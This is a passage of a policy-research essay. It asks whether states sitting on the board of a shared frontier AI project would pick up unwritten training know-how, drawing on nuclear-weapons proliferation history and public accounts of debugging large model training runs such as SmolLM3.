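# Whether Taking Part in Governing a Frontier AI Project Passes On Unwritten Know-How

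## The question and the terms it needs

A frontier AI project trains models at the limit of what current methods and budgets allow. Researchers have proposed that governments share such a project, with a host training the models and participants helping to govern the project. The host would probably not give participants its documents, code or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a finished model). But people also learn by watching and asking, and how much participants would learn about training large models this way is an open question.

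A state might agree to stop training frontier models in return for a board seat, a quarterly technical briefing and one visit a year to the main site. After two years, its delegates would have attended eight briefings and toured the site twice. They would have voted on budgets and release dates, and perhaps on whether to pay for repeating a training run that went wrong. They would hold no copies of anything, but they would have spent many hours with engineers who were answering questions. What would they know that could help someone in their own country train a large model?

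Both the host and the states that take seats need the answer. If taking part in governance passes on a lot of unwritten know-how, the host loses part of its lead with each seat it gives away. If it passes on hardly any, the host can be generous with seats, and a state that took one in the hope of catching up later has misjudged the deal.

### Proposals for joint projects

Many of the proposals borrow the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage described a "CERN for AI" as a single civilian development effort that pools the resources of many countries and companies. He left open which countries would join and what would persuade them to. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, gives ultimate control to the member countries. These would at first be EU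 and EEA states plus partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The blueprint also suggests tiers of membership, so that the project could admit more countries later and still protect sensitive technology.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) is more specific about what partners would get. The last of his four institutions is a partnership between the US, its allies and private companies, modelled on the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35. That programme has three tiers of countries, which differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive, whether they can bid for subcontracts and how early they get the aircraft. In the AI version, the clusters would be in the US, under American security. Belfield considers voting schemes but expects the US to reject them because it could be outvoted. Allies would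 be notified and consulted, and could leave. He would exclude China because of the risk of espionage.

Belfield also argues that a joint project would have to tell its members when a frontier run will happen, how long it will last, how much computing power it will use and on which datasets. He counts this as an advantage because it would make secret runs harder. But this is also technical information, which the partners would get simply by being partners.

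Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a different structure, based on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Western governments set up in the 1960s. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a governor on the board, and major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding members. Countries that stay outside but give up frontier training would get a share of the equity and cheap, restricted use of the models over the internet. The state in the opening case falls between a small member and one of these outsiders.

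Under the Forethought plan, each founding member would hold an encrypted piece of the weights, which nobody could read until two thirds of the founders agreed, so a founder's piece would have no technical use on its own. But half of the computing power would be located in founding countries other than the United States, where local staff would presumably see far more of the operation than a delegation would in a day. The draft treaty also bans unapproved training only above 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, so a participant could lawfully apply what it had learned to smaller training runs.

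*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists a joint global project among the conditions under which states might relax a treaty that restricts frontier development. Everyone outside the project would remain under the original limits. The paper acknowledges that this plan would require a perhaps unprecedented degree of coordination.

No joint project of this kind was running in December 2026. Europe has come closest. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, European countries have agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab with over €1 billion of initial funding, and expect it to start work in the second quarter of 2027. The European Commission has also picked a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters (weights). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils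 plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that the model will be openly available, so the weights will not be withheld from partners. EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, offered the winner a modest share of its capacity, at most 2.5% for a year.

The United States and China have only talked about AI, though they now do so officially. After the September 2026 summit, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it is unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each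 side would tell the other. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the US Treasury Secretary as saying that the two presidents agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement concerns how the armed forces use AI and has no bearing on how anyone trains it. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* describes a plan closer to the opening case, in which the governments mean to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models. If they do, specialists from each country will explain working methods to specialists from the other.

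### What a training job is

A training job is one continuous effort to train a model on a large cluster of chips, including the monitoring, repairs and restarts. The model starts out as a huge set of random numbers, called weights. A program feeds it a batch of data, mostly text cut into short pieces called tokens, and the model predicts the next token at each point. The program measures the error in these predictions, calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce it slightly, and makes the adjustments. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months.

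No single chip could hold a frontier model or finish training it in a lifetime, so engineers divide the work among thousands of chips that have to stay synchronized. One faulty chip can hold up all the others. The software saves the state of the whole job at intervals, and after a failure the team restarts from the last good copy. People watch the error curve and the machines around the clock. When something looks odd, they decide whether to wait, make a repair, go back to an earlier copy or change a setting.

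Mistakes in a frontier training run are expensive. Belfield put the cost of a run in 2024 at $10–100 million and the cost of the cluster at roughly ten times that. He noted that training the most capable systems takes months and ties up a large share of a company's computing power. He says a run needs chips, data, energy and talent. A country can buy the first three if sellers allow it, but the unwritten knowledge comes with the talent.

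A little arithmetic shows how far a few bare facts can go. For the standard design of language model, the computing needed for training is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights in use for each token and D the number of tokens. Suppose a delegate hears that a run will take 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and later that the dataset holds 15 trillion tokens. Dividing the first figure by six times the second gives about 1.1 trillion weights. Nobody in the room has disclosed the size of the model, and the delegate has it anyway. A board that approves computing budgets could hardly avoid hearing the first figure.

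### Knowledge that nobody has put into words

Someone can know a model's size without knowing how to train it. The useful idea for describing the rest is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have not put into words, or cannot, and that documents alone therefore do not convey. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". The historian Michael Aaron Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi was arguing against state planning of science and thought this knowledge so personal that no state could ever possess it. In his view, then, a government could not gather such know-how through its delegates.

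Passing on tacit knowledge is hard but possible, and it has usually taken people who stay. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, the early atom smasher that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on it, yet other laboratories often could not build one without one of his former students. When Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure the project succeeded. Tacit knowledge can also stop being tacit. At first, only one gifted technician in each laboratory could get the polymerase chain reaction, the standard way of copying DNA, to work. Now laboratories buy a machine that does it. Parts of AI training may well also come to rely less on tacit knowledge, as engineers turn habits into software.

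The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that the word "tacit" covers three kinds of knowledge that stay unspoken for different reasons.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that could be stated but has not been. For example, a cook might pass on a cake recipe without mentioning that her oven runs hot, because she has used no other oven and does not know that this matters. Or she might leave out a spice on purpose. In either case, she could supply the missing information in one sentence if she chose to or if the other cook knew to ask.

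Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and the trained eye, and the usual example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi worked out that a cyclist stays upright by steering into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of lean divided by the square of the speed. This rule is correct, but it doesn't help a child on a first bicycle, who has to practise. The closest equivalent in a control room is the engineer who glances at an error curve and sees trouble before she can say why.

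Another kind, collective tacit knowledge, belongs to a group. Someone who cycles well at home can be a danger in another country's traffic, where drivers and cyclists have a different understanding of who gives way. Nobody there could write down all of that understanding, and it changes with the group's habits. A newcomer learns it by living there. A training team's sense of which risks are worth a week of the cluster's time is probably also collective tacit knowledge.

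Secrecy differs from all three because it concerns who may have a piece of knowledge, and a secret may be written out in full. Model weights are an extreme case, since they are stored in full on a disk and the host guards them because a thief could copy them perfectly. The engineer's ability to recognize a bad curve may not be secret, but a visitor still cannot leave with it. Knowledge is both secret and, in Collins's sense, relational when the host's staff have never written it down and have orders not to mention it. Uncodified knowledge is a looser term for anything known but not written down. A start date that a team agreed aloud and remembers is uncodified but not tacit.

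### Talking, doing and knowing where to look

Delegates mostly talk and listen, so what they can learn largely depends on what talk alone can teach. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a technical field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the field competently with the people who do that work, without being able to do it. Collins himself is an example of the second kind. He had spent about thirty years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, but he could not have built or run a detector. In a 2006 test, he and one of these physicists answered the same questions in writing, and nine specialists tried to pick out the real physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two wrongly picked Collins.

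The test shows that conversation can teach an outsider enough to follow an argument between experts and notice what they avoid saying. But Collins had decades of conversation, and the delegate in the opening case, with eight briefings, has had only a few days. A government could reduce the time needed by sending someone who already trains models at home. That delegate would arrive with contributory expertise and need to learn only what is specific to the host.

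That delegate would listen for search-narrowing information, meaning facts, such as which approach worked or failed, that spare the receiver dead ends without teaching any skill. Dennis mentions the plainest example, that anyone who sets out to build an atomic bomb today knows it can be done. Suppose a team has nine plausible ways to fix a problem, only one of which works, and each takes two months to try. Trying them in random order takes five attempts on average, or ten months. If a board paper read aloud shows that the host abandoned six of the nine, the average falls to two attempts, or four months. If somebody names the one that worked, it takes two months. The team is no more skilled than before, and it saves nothing unless it has the chips and people to make the attempts, which are part of what economists call absorptive capacity.

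An engineer can let a fact of this kind slip over lunch, because it fits into a sentence, but cannot pass on skill at reading error curves that way. Rules on what delegates may see and hear would therefore affect these two kinds of knowledge very differently, and a single figure for how much "leaks" would hide the difference. This report should ask which kinds of knowledge delegates can pick up from site visits, from briefings and in the boardroom. The answer is best measured in time and money saved, since Dennis concluded that, for nuclear weapons, a lack of tacit knowledge tends to slow a programme and raise its cost but seldom stops it.

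## What nuclear weapons programmes learned that documents did not carry

Nuclear weapons are the best-recorded case of states trying to repeat a technical feat from someone else's papers. New programmes got written knowledge from spies, allies and official histories, and historians have since worked out how much work remained. A state taking part in a joint AI project would be in the reverse position, because it would meet the people but get no papers. It would hope to learn from them roughly what the papers left out in the nuclear case, so the nuclear record gives some idea of how much there is to learn.

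### The uninvention argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that it may be possible to uninvent nuclear weapons, which most people who write about them assume is impossible. MacKenzie reprinted the article nearly unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996), and most later work on the subject starts from it.

The usual assumption that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented holds if builders need only explicit knowledge, the kind that people can write down, store and copy. Much of this knowledge is public and will stay public. But if designers also depend on judgment that they pass to one another in person, and all the work stopped for about two generations, the last people with that judgment would die without successors. Later engineers could still build a weapon with the help of the surviving papers, but they would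 have to rediscover much of what the first designers had learned. A long enough break would therefore uninvent the weapons in an "important (though qualified) sense". The two researchers said in The Independent that reinvention was possible but would be much harder than people commonly thought.

Even if this tacit knowledge were lost, later engineers would know that nuclear weapons can be built. They could borrow skills from nuclear power and conventional weapons work, and a crude design might need less judgment than the sophisticated ones in today's arsenals. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) has since treated the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of a larger process of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with changes to its materials, institutions and the way people talk about the weapons.

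A state that starts today from another country's documents is in much the same position as those later engineers. So the argument also concerns how nuclear weapons spread, and most of the evidence for it comes from the history of that spread and from the laboratories.

The earliest evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By the spring of 1943 its physicists had set out the idea of the bomb on paper in some detail. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once someone had produced the material for it. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of the added staff worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected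 to be simple.

Los Alamos shows that knowing the physics was not enough to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted that it doesn't quite show the rest was tacit. The physicists may only have lacked knowledge that metallurgists and engineers could have written down.

### What designers could not write down

The interviews address this doubt more directly. MacKenzie and Spinardi, who had no security clearance, spoke to nearly fifty current or retired members of the weapons laboratories, including designers and the computing specialists who supported them. The interviewers asked about the design process, not about any particular weapon.

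By the late 1980s designers worked with computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines, but they said these programs did not contain everything the laboratories knew. The programs left out some of the physics and approximated other parts, and sometimes they gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25% of it. Between 10% and 30% of American tests served to check the models rather than a weapon.

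Designers filled the gap with judgment, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter. One designer tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". New designers, who already had a background in relevant physics, learned it by working beside senior ones. They took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Dennis also gives ten years, and says the United States had only fifty such people even at the height of the Cold War. The interviews suggest that fifty is too low for the peak. One interviewee put the number at about eighty around 1976 and fifty in the late 1980s, and another counted about seventy in the late 1980s.

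Designers also exercised this judgment as a group. Senior colleagues reviewed every proposal, and a Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one in twenty ever reached a full test. Production depended on unwritten knowledge too. Specifications were never exact enough to guarantee an identical product, so factory staff learned to fill the gaps. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, a designer had to decide whether it mattered. Livermore received 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each weapon system.

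People who say that nobody can replace their judgment deserve some suspicion, and the weapons designers had a particular reason to say it. A ban on nuclear tests was under discussion, and many of them opposed it, arguing that designers cannot keep their judgment without tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasonably answered that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computing specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge, even though the specialists might have liked to claim that their programs were sufficient.

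A more serious limit is that most of the interviewees had worked only on very refined weapons, designed so close to their limits that small errors could cause failure. Older, bulkier designs were more forgiving. The same may be true of AI. A state that wants to train a model somewhat behind the frontier probably needs less of this judgment than the host does. If the host asks its own engineers how indispensable they are, they will describe work at the frontier, where the job is hardest.

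### Programmes that had the papers

If documents were sufficient, a state that had them and the necessary material should have found the remaining work easy. To test this, MacKenzie and Spinardi compared what each new programme had received with what it still had to do. Their dates for the first five programmes are below.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Help with weapon design from an earlier programme |
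|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed documents, but no people |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little |

The other countries all took longer than the Americans, who had started from nothing, but those with more help were not consistently faster. Britain, which had people who had been at Los Alamos, took longer than the Soviet Union, which had only papers, and as long as France, which apparently had neither. Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while British ministries were slow to release skilled staff. All of these countries also had to produce their own nuclear material, which usually took far more money and labour than the design did. For these reasons, MacKenzie and Spinardi refused to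 estimate how long the design work alone took, and the Soviet Union's four years cannot be treated as the delay caused by missing tacit knowledge.

How the Soviet project went is better evidence than how long it took. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a description and a detailed diagram of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists were already working on their own design but decided that a copy was safer. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people for the new design centre. An official asked why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. Khariton later said that his people "had to do all the same calculations and experiments", and that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the amount of experimental work. Most of the trouble was in engineering and manufacture, and in 1948 the government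 had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer to run that side.

The papers did help the Soviets narrow their search, though. The Americans had pursued several approaches at once because they did not know which would succeed. With Fuchs's material and the official history that the US government published in 1945, the Soviets felt safe pursuing fewer, which spared a poor country the expense of a second full-scale effort alongside the first.

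News of success can have a similar effect without any papers. After the war, many in France believed that only a superpower could build a bomb. The British test of 1952 undermined that belief, and two years later the French government committed to a programme. In AI, anyone can already see that large training runs work, so a board seat would not add that knowledge. But the board might hear about things that outsiders do not yet know to be possible.

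China's experience shows that experts can be present without passing on much of what they know. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb in 1957 but broke the promise. It did send advisers, including two weapon designers whom their Chinese counterparts remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960, the two left behind some shredded papers, which the Chinese could still read and found useful. Soviet help mattered more in related fields, where it included a reactor and general training for thousands of nuclear engineers.

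The American laboratory at Livermore is the favourite example of writers on tacit knowledge, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The US government set up Livermore in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon before. The core of the group was about forty people from Berkeley, half of them physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Their first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed, and the first left the tower that held the device standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 gave less than a tenth of the expected yield. Livermore had its first success in March 1955.

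Livermore had full access to the documents, in the same country and the same language, and still failed for two years. But it had chosen to try new materials and designs from the start rather than copy Los Alamos, and novel designs often fail even in experienced hands. The first tests of the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded was evidence against a strong version of their argument. A cautious reading is that good documents help a team that copies closely and has time to solve the practical problems, but help much less with judging which changes are safe.

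Pakistan's programme is a clearer test of whether a country can copy a bomb from its design, though the evidence is weaker. US officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested. According to press reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Even so, the Pakistanis took several years to master the design. One American official remarked that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis concludes that the gift had little effect on Pakistan's speed, though nobody can know how long Pakistan would have taken without it.

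Libya gained the least from its purchases. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology abroad, apparently promised Muammar Gaddafi's government a complete production system. Dennis could not identify anyone in Libya who could have used one, and he noted that Gaddafi often bought advanced weapons that his forces could not operate. Even with a full delivery, Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill. Libya lacked absorptive capacity, which may be a better name for the problem than a lack of tacit knowledge, because talking more with experts would have helped it no more than buying more equipment.

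Iraq had much more to build on, including trained scientists, plenty of money and a good collection of foreign machinery and software. Its programme began in the mid-1970s but had still not produced a weapon by 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 caused part of the delay, but the inspectors who dismantled the programme after the Gulf War found that its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people. Iraqi designers had produced at least five designs, each better than the one before, without settling on any of them. Automated equipment had made the task easier but had not removed the need for skilled people.

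### Scattered skills, novices and small teams

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has questioned whether the knowledge was held by a small circle of master designers. He holds that it was spread over many specialties and changed form when testing stopped. The interviews partly support his view. Machinists, explosives specialists and programmers each had skills that the designers lacked, and an earlier pause in testing, from 1958 to 1961, had already changed how people worked. With no tests against which to check their computer programs, staff relied on the programs more and came to trust them more. They lost that confidence when a test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons.

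Sims's objection weakens the idea that knowledge is lost with a generation, since an organisation may replace an old skill with a different one. But it also means that a state would find it harder to learn from outside. If the knowledge is spread across forty specialties, no single friendly expert can pass on all of it, and a delegate who gets to know three engineers very well has met people from only three of those specialties.

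The Nth Country Experiment seems at first to refute the argument. In 1964 Livermore hired two young physicists with no special knowledge of nuclear weapons, later added a third, and asked them to design one from public sources. According to the National Security Archive (2025), they finished in the spring of 1967, after about three person-years of work. A senior weapons designer told them their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", and the State Department called it workable in a notice.

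Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, warned against making much of the experiment's result. Censors have removed most of the official report, but the surviving parts show that Livermore's reviewers ran their own calculations, using programs the young physicists did not have, and got different numbers. The reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein found no evidence that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned, apart from a remark that one of the physicists recalled decades later. A paper design also leaves out producing the fissile material and manufacturing the weapon, which gave the Soviets most of their trouble.

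The novices also had help from experienced designers, whose names they never learned. When they wanted to try something, they described the test in writing, and the designers calculated what would have happened and sent back the answer. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) mentions this arrangement only in passing, but it matters a good deal because each answer drew on programs and judgment that the laboratory had built up over years of real tests. The novices benefited from that skill every time they asked a question, without acquiring it themselves. A delegate who can put well-chosen questions to the host's engineers would be in a similar position.

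Livermore's managers made the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" gave away enough to spoil the experiment. Although an expression cannot teach anyone to design a weapon, it can show a competent person whether a guess is right. These physicists were very competent, and the laboratory placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

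The evidence hardest to reconcile with the uninvention argument comes from gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who once advised the State Department, argued from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly all states could build basic machines without foreign help. He described interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations in MIT News' *3 Questions*. Reported counts vary: Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports 14 countries that succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", while LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* has 13 of 20 managing without outside help. By either count, most of these programmes did something that the tacit knowledge argument suggests would be very difficult.

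Making the material for a bomb with centrifuges is a different job from designing the weapon, but Kemp's explanation is general. Centrifuge technology had not advanced since the 1960s, while ordinary industry had improved until once-special skills were common. The teams already had most of what they needed, including tacit knowledge, from other work, and they got the rest from public documents. Kemp said the remaining difficulty was running a research programme at all, which he thought had limited Libya and possibly Iraq.

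It probably also helped that engineers could try, fail and try again without losing much. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) recounts how Iranian engineers kept losing centrifuges without knowing why, until they found that the assembly staff needed gloves, because traces of sweat from their bare hands were enough to unbalance the machines. Nobody had told them this, though an experienced visitor could have done so in one sentence. It was relational tacit knowledge, like the cook's hot oven. Without the visitor, the engineers lost some machines and probably a few weeks before they knew it as well as anyone.

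Carrigan's main finding is that states that succeeded in building nuclear weapons almost always used their own scientists. Few unemployed Soviet weapons scientists sold their skills to new nuclear states after the Cold War, although Western governments feared they would. Many of the successful states had sent their first generation of scientists abroad for training, usually in peaceful nuclear work, and then brought them home. South Africa sent five future laboratory heads to the Argonne laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. These were working placements, in which people learned by doing the job. Nothing in this history suggests that a delegation visiting for a day and leaving with its notes would have trained a future laboratory head.

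Dennis's view that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper fits this mixed evidence better than either the strong claim or its dismissal. He expected the extra failures to come early in a programme. He cites North Korea as an example of how hard it is to stop a state with money, time, a civilian nuclear industry and enough determination. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction in a machine. One benefit of the delay is that other governments have longer to notice the programme.

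### What carries over to AI training

Nuclear knowledge was hard to transfer partly because some of it was physical craft. For at least one inspection step, no instrument the laboratories tried was as good as a trained human eye. AI training involves little such craft. Technicians install and repair the machines, but most of the work is software, which can be copied exactly, as machined parts never could be. The host's files therefore probably contain a larger share of what a builder needs than Fuchs's papers did, so a host that keeps its code and weights to itself withholds more than a nuclear power would by locking up its blueprints.

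Testing differs even more between the two fields. A nuclear test was expensive and politically awkward, destroyed the instruments nearest to it, and gave the designers a total from which to guess what had happened inside. That is a large part of why a designer needed ten years. An AI engineer gets feedback while the run is still going and can train hundreds of small models in a year, so there is no good reason to assume she also needs ten years. A receiving state with its own chips and competent staff could discover many of the host's unwritten tricks by trial and error, much as the Iranians learned to use gloves.

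The largest training jobs are closer to the nuclear case. Even a leading company can afford few of them, and a method that worked on a small model may fail on a big one. Deciding which small-scale results to trust takes the same kind of judgment that a weapon designer applies to his computer programs. Feedback on these decisions is slow, and few people have had much of it. If AI training involves anything like the judgment that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, it is most likely to do so here.

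The centrifuge builders Kemp describes were working toward a fixed target. AI methods change from month to month, so a trick that a delegate hears about may be useless by the following year, when the host has moved on to other methods. This protects a host that wants to stay ahead, but not one that wants to stop others from reaching a given level of capability, because that level becomes easier to reach as chips, published methods and engineers' general skill improve.

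A participant would also have no design to copy, whereas the Soviets had Fuchs's diagram. It would have to design its own training run with only an outline of what had worked elsewhere. Livermore's staff chose a similar position, with far better documents, and failed twice in public. But a state with a modest cluster could fail cheaply in private first, which Livermore's staff could not.

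## The unwritten part of running a large training job

Teams that release a large model often publish a technical report on its design, data and test scores. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a long guide to what such reports leave out, written by engineers at Hugging Face, which builds and hosts openly available AI models. It says that published reports show only what worked, with "a bit of rosy retrospection". They omit the dead ends, the sudden rises in error and the debugging at two in the morning. A participant in a joint project would hope to learn about these problems from the host's staff.

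The guide follows the making of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Hugging Face trained it on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 chips for nearly a month. At about six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or roughly a five-hundredth of a run of 10<sup>26</sup>. We can therefore learn little from it about problems that arise only at the frontier, but the job went through the same stages as a larger one.

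### Small trials and the choice of settings

Before a full run, engineers test ideas on small models or in short runs, called ablations. They change one thing at a time so they know what caused any difference. Hugging Face's standard trial used a model with 1 billion parameters and took a day and a half on eight chips. The team ran more than a hundred trials of various sizes. Trials and debugging together took 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

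A technical report lists the choices a team kept. A list of the ones it tried and rejected would save another team a lot of chip time, and is probably the most useful information a training project produces for narrowing the search. For example, earlier research had recommended that computer code make up a quarter of the training data, because code seemed to help with other subjects too. Hugging Face tried this, saw scores on English tests fall sharply, and cut the share to 10%. Before Hugging Face's guide came out, a rival would have had to run that trial itself or hear about it from someone on the team.

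But the result came from one small model and one dataset. A small model has less room for varied material, so a team building a larger one could not simply copy the 10%. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that a change that hurts in a small trial will also hurt at full scale, while a change that helps needs a longer test before anyone relies on it. The rule is easy to pass on, but it doesn't specify how long that test should be.

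A decision by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi gives a better idea of the judgment involved. Its report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), covers six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The team had to choose the batch size, the number of tokens the program reads before each adjustment of the weights. It first planned on 67 million, close to the figure the Chinese company DeepSeek had published for a similar run. It then tested a scaled-down version of this plan against batches half as large on three small models. The smaller batches lowered the error on the training data by 3–5%. On text the models had not trained on, the gain was 1.1% for one model and 0.4% for another, and the third did very slightly worse.

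The K2 Team halved the batch size for the big model. Another team could have looked at the same numbers and kept to the plan, and nobody can check which choice was better, because the K2 Team trained the model only once. The numbers are public, but readers can't tell from them why the team found them convincing.

Choosing the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, seems to take judgment even though there is a simple method for it. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture by Sam Foreman (2026) of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes the method. The engineer tries a range of rates for a few hundred steps, finds the point where training breaks down and picks a rate just below it. Foreman's team used this method for a model with 80 billion parameters and tried several optimizers, which are formulas for turning the measured error into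 adjustments. Three of them failed within 14 steps, and the one that had looked safest in the trials failed first.

Foreman traced the failures to the chips' number format, which was inadequate for a model of that width. No learning rate would have fixed that. His remedy was a slower start and a cap on how far any one batch could move the weights. A 2022 talk for @Scale, a series of engineering conferences, had already discussed the limits of carrying over results from small experiments. The talk covered the making of OPT-175B, Meta's model with 175 billion parameters.

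### Launching SmolLM3

Hugging Face had tested SmolLM3's design, data and settings, but the job slowed down badly within hours of the launch. The engineers suspected the hardware and found that the slowdowns coincided with slow disk reads. The shared storage system was too full to hold all 24 terabytes of training data, so it kept moving parts elsewhere and fetching them back. The team copied the data onto every machine. It also kept a spare machine with the data already loaded, because copying everything to a replacement took an hour and a half.

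The job still slowed down at intervals. The engineers got the same slowdowns on any single machine they picked, so a few faulty machines could not be the cause. The one remaining difference from the trials was the planned length of the run. The program that fed data to the model was building an index that grew with the number of steps, and in the short trials the index was too small to matter. The team replaced this program with the one from its previous project.

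The speed recovered, but the error curve looked noisier than before. This reminded the engineers of a shuffling fault they had found a few years earlier, so they checked for something similar. The replacement program was reading long documents straight through, so a single bad file could fill a whole batch. Reshuffling the data took about an hour.

Someone could explain any of these fixes in one sentence of conversation. A new team could also have found them without help, but it would have taken longer to work out where to look. In the last case, the engineers saved time because they had seen that kind of noise before.

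### The shared seed

Training then ran for two days with the error falling and nothing in the logs that looked wrong. The team also routinely gave test questions to saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints, and compared the scores with those of its previous model, SmolLM2, at the same stage. SmolLM2 was smaller, with 1.7 billion parameters, and had somewhat worse data, so SmolLM3 should have been ahead. But after about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3's scores were lower and improving too slowly.

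The engineers listed what had changed since SmolLM2. They had already tested every change to the design and the data in trials, so they turned to the training software. SmolLM2 had fitted on a single chip, but SmolLM3 was too big, so the software split each layer between two chips, a technique called tensor parallelism. Nobody had tested this separately, because the trials of the 3-billion-parameter model had also used it and their results had seemed reasonable.

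To test whether dividing the layers was to blame, the team trained a model of SmolLM2's size with SmolLM3's design, data and settings, once with the layers divided and once without. The divided version did consistently worse. The engineers then compared the two versions' weights and found the mistake. The processes on the two chips had generated their random starting weights from the same value, called a seed, so the two halves of each layer did not start out independent of each other. The model could still learn, but less efficiently.

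Giving each parallel process its own seed fixed the fault and took two lines of code. Hugging Face found and fixed it within a day of noticing the poor scores, then ran further checks and restarted the whole job. The debugging and the lost training used 46,080 chip-hours, about a tenth of the project's total.

The sentence about seeds would have helped another team only if that team had made the same mistake. A delegate could take it home without knowing whether it mattered there, and an engineer at Hugging Face would have had little reason to mention it. It would most likely have come up if a visitor had described a large model that was lagging behind a smaller one and asked what might cause that. Like the point about gloves in the Iranian centrifuge workshop, it was relational tacit knowledge.

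Diagnosing the fault took much more, because the engineers had to distrust a healthy-looking error curve, remember which parts of the system they had never tested separately, and design a trial that isolated one of them. Despite their experience, they had made the mistake and missed it in their own trials, so experience helped them more in recovering from the fault than in avoiding it.

They also had SmolLM2's scores at each stage, which are a record rather than a skill. A team training its first model has no such record and might well have let the run finish. Hugging Face advises newcomers to ask the developers of open models for their intermediate checkpoints. Checkpoints have become easier to get, since the K2 Team has published 380 of them, along with the logs of 58 training runs.

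### Sudden rises in error

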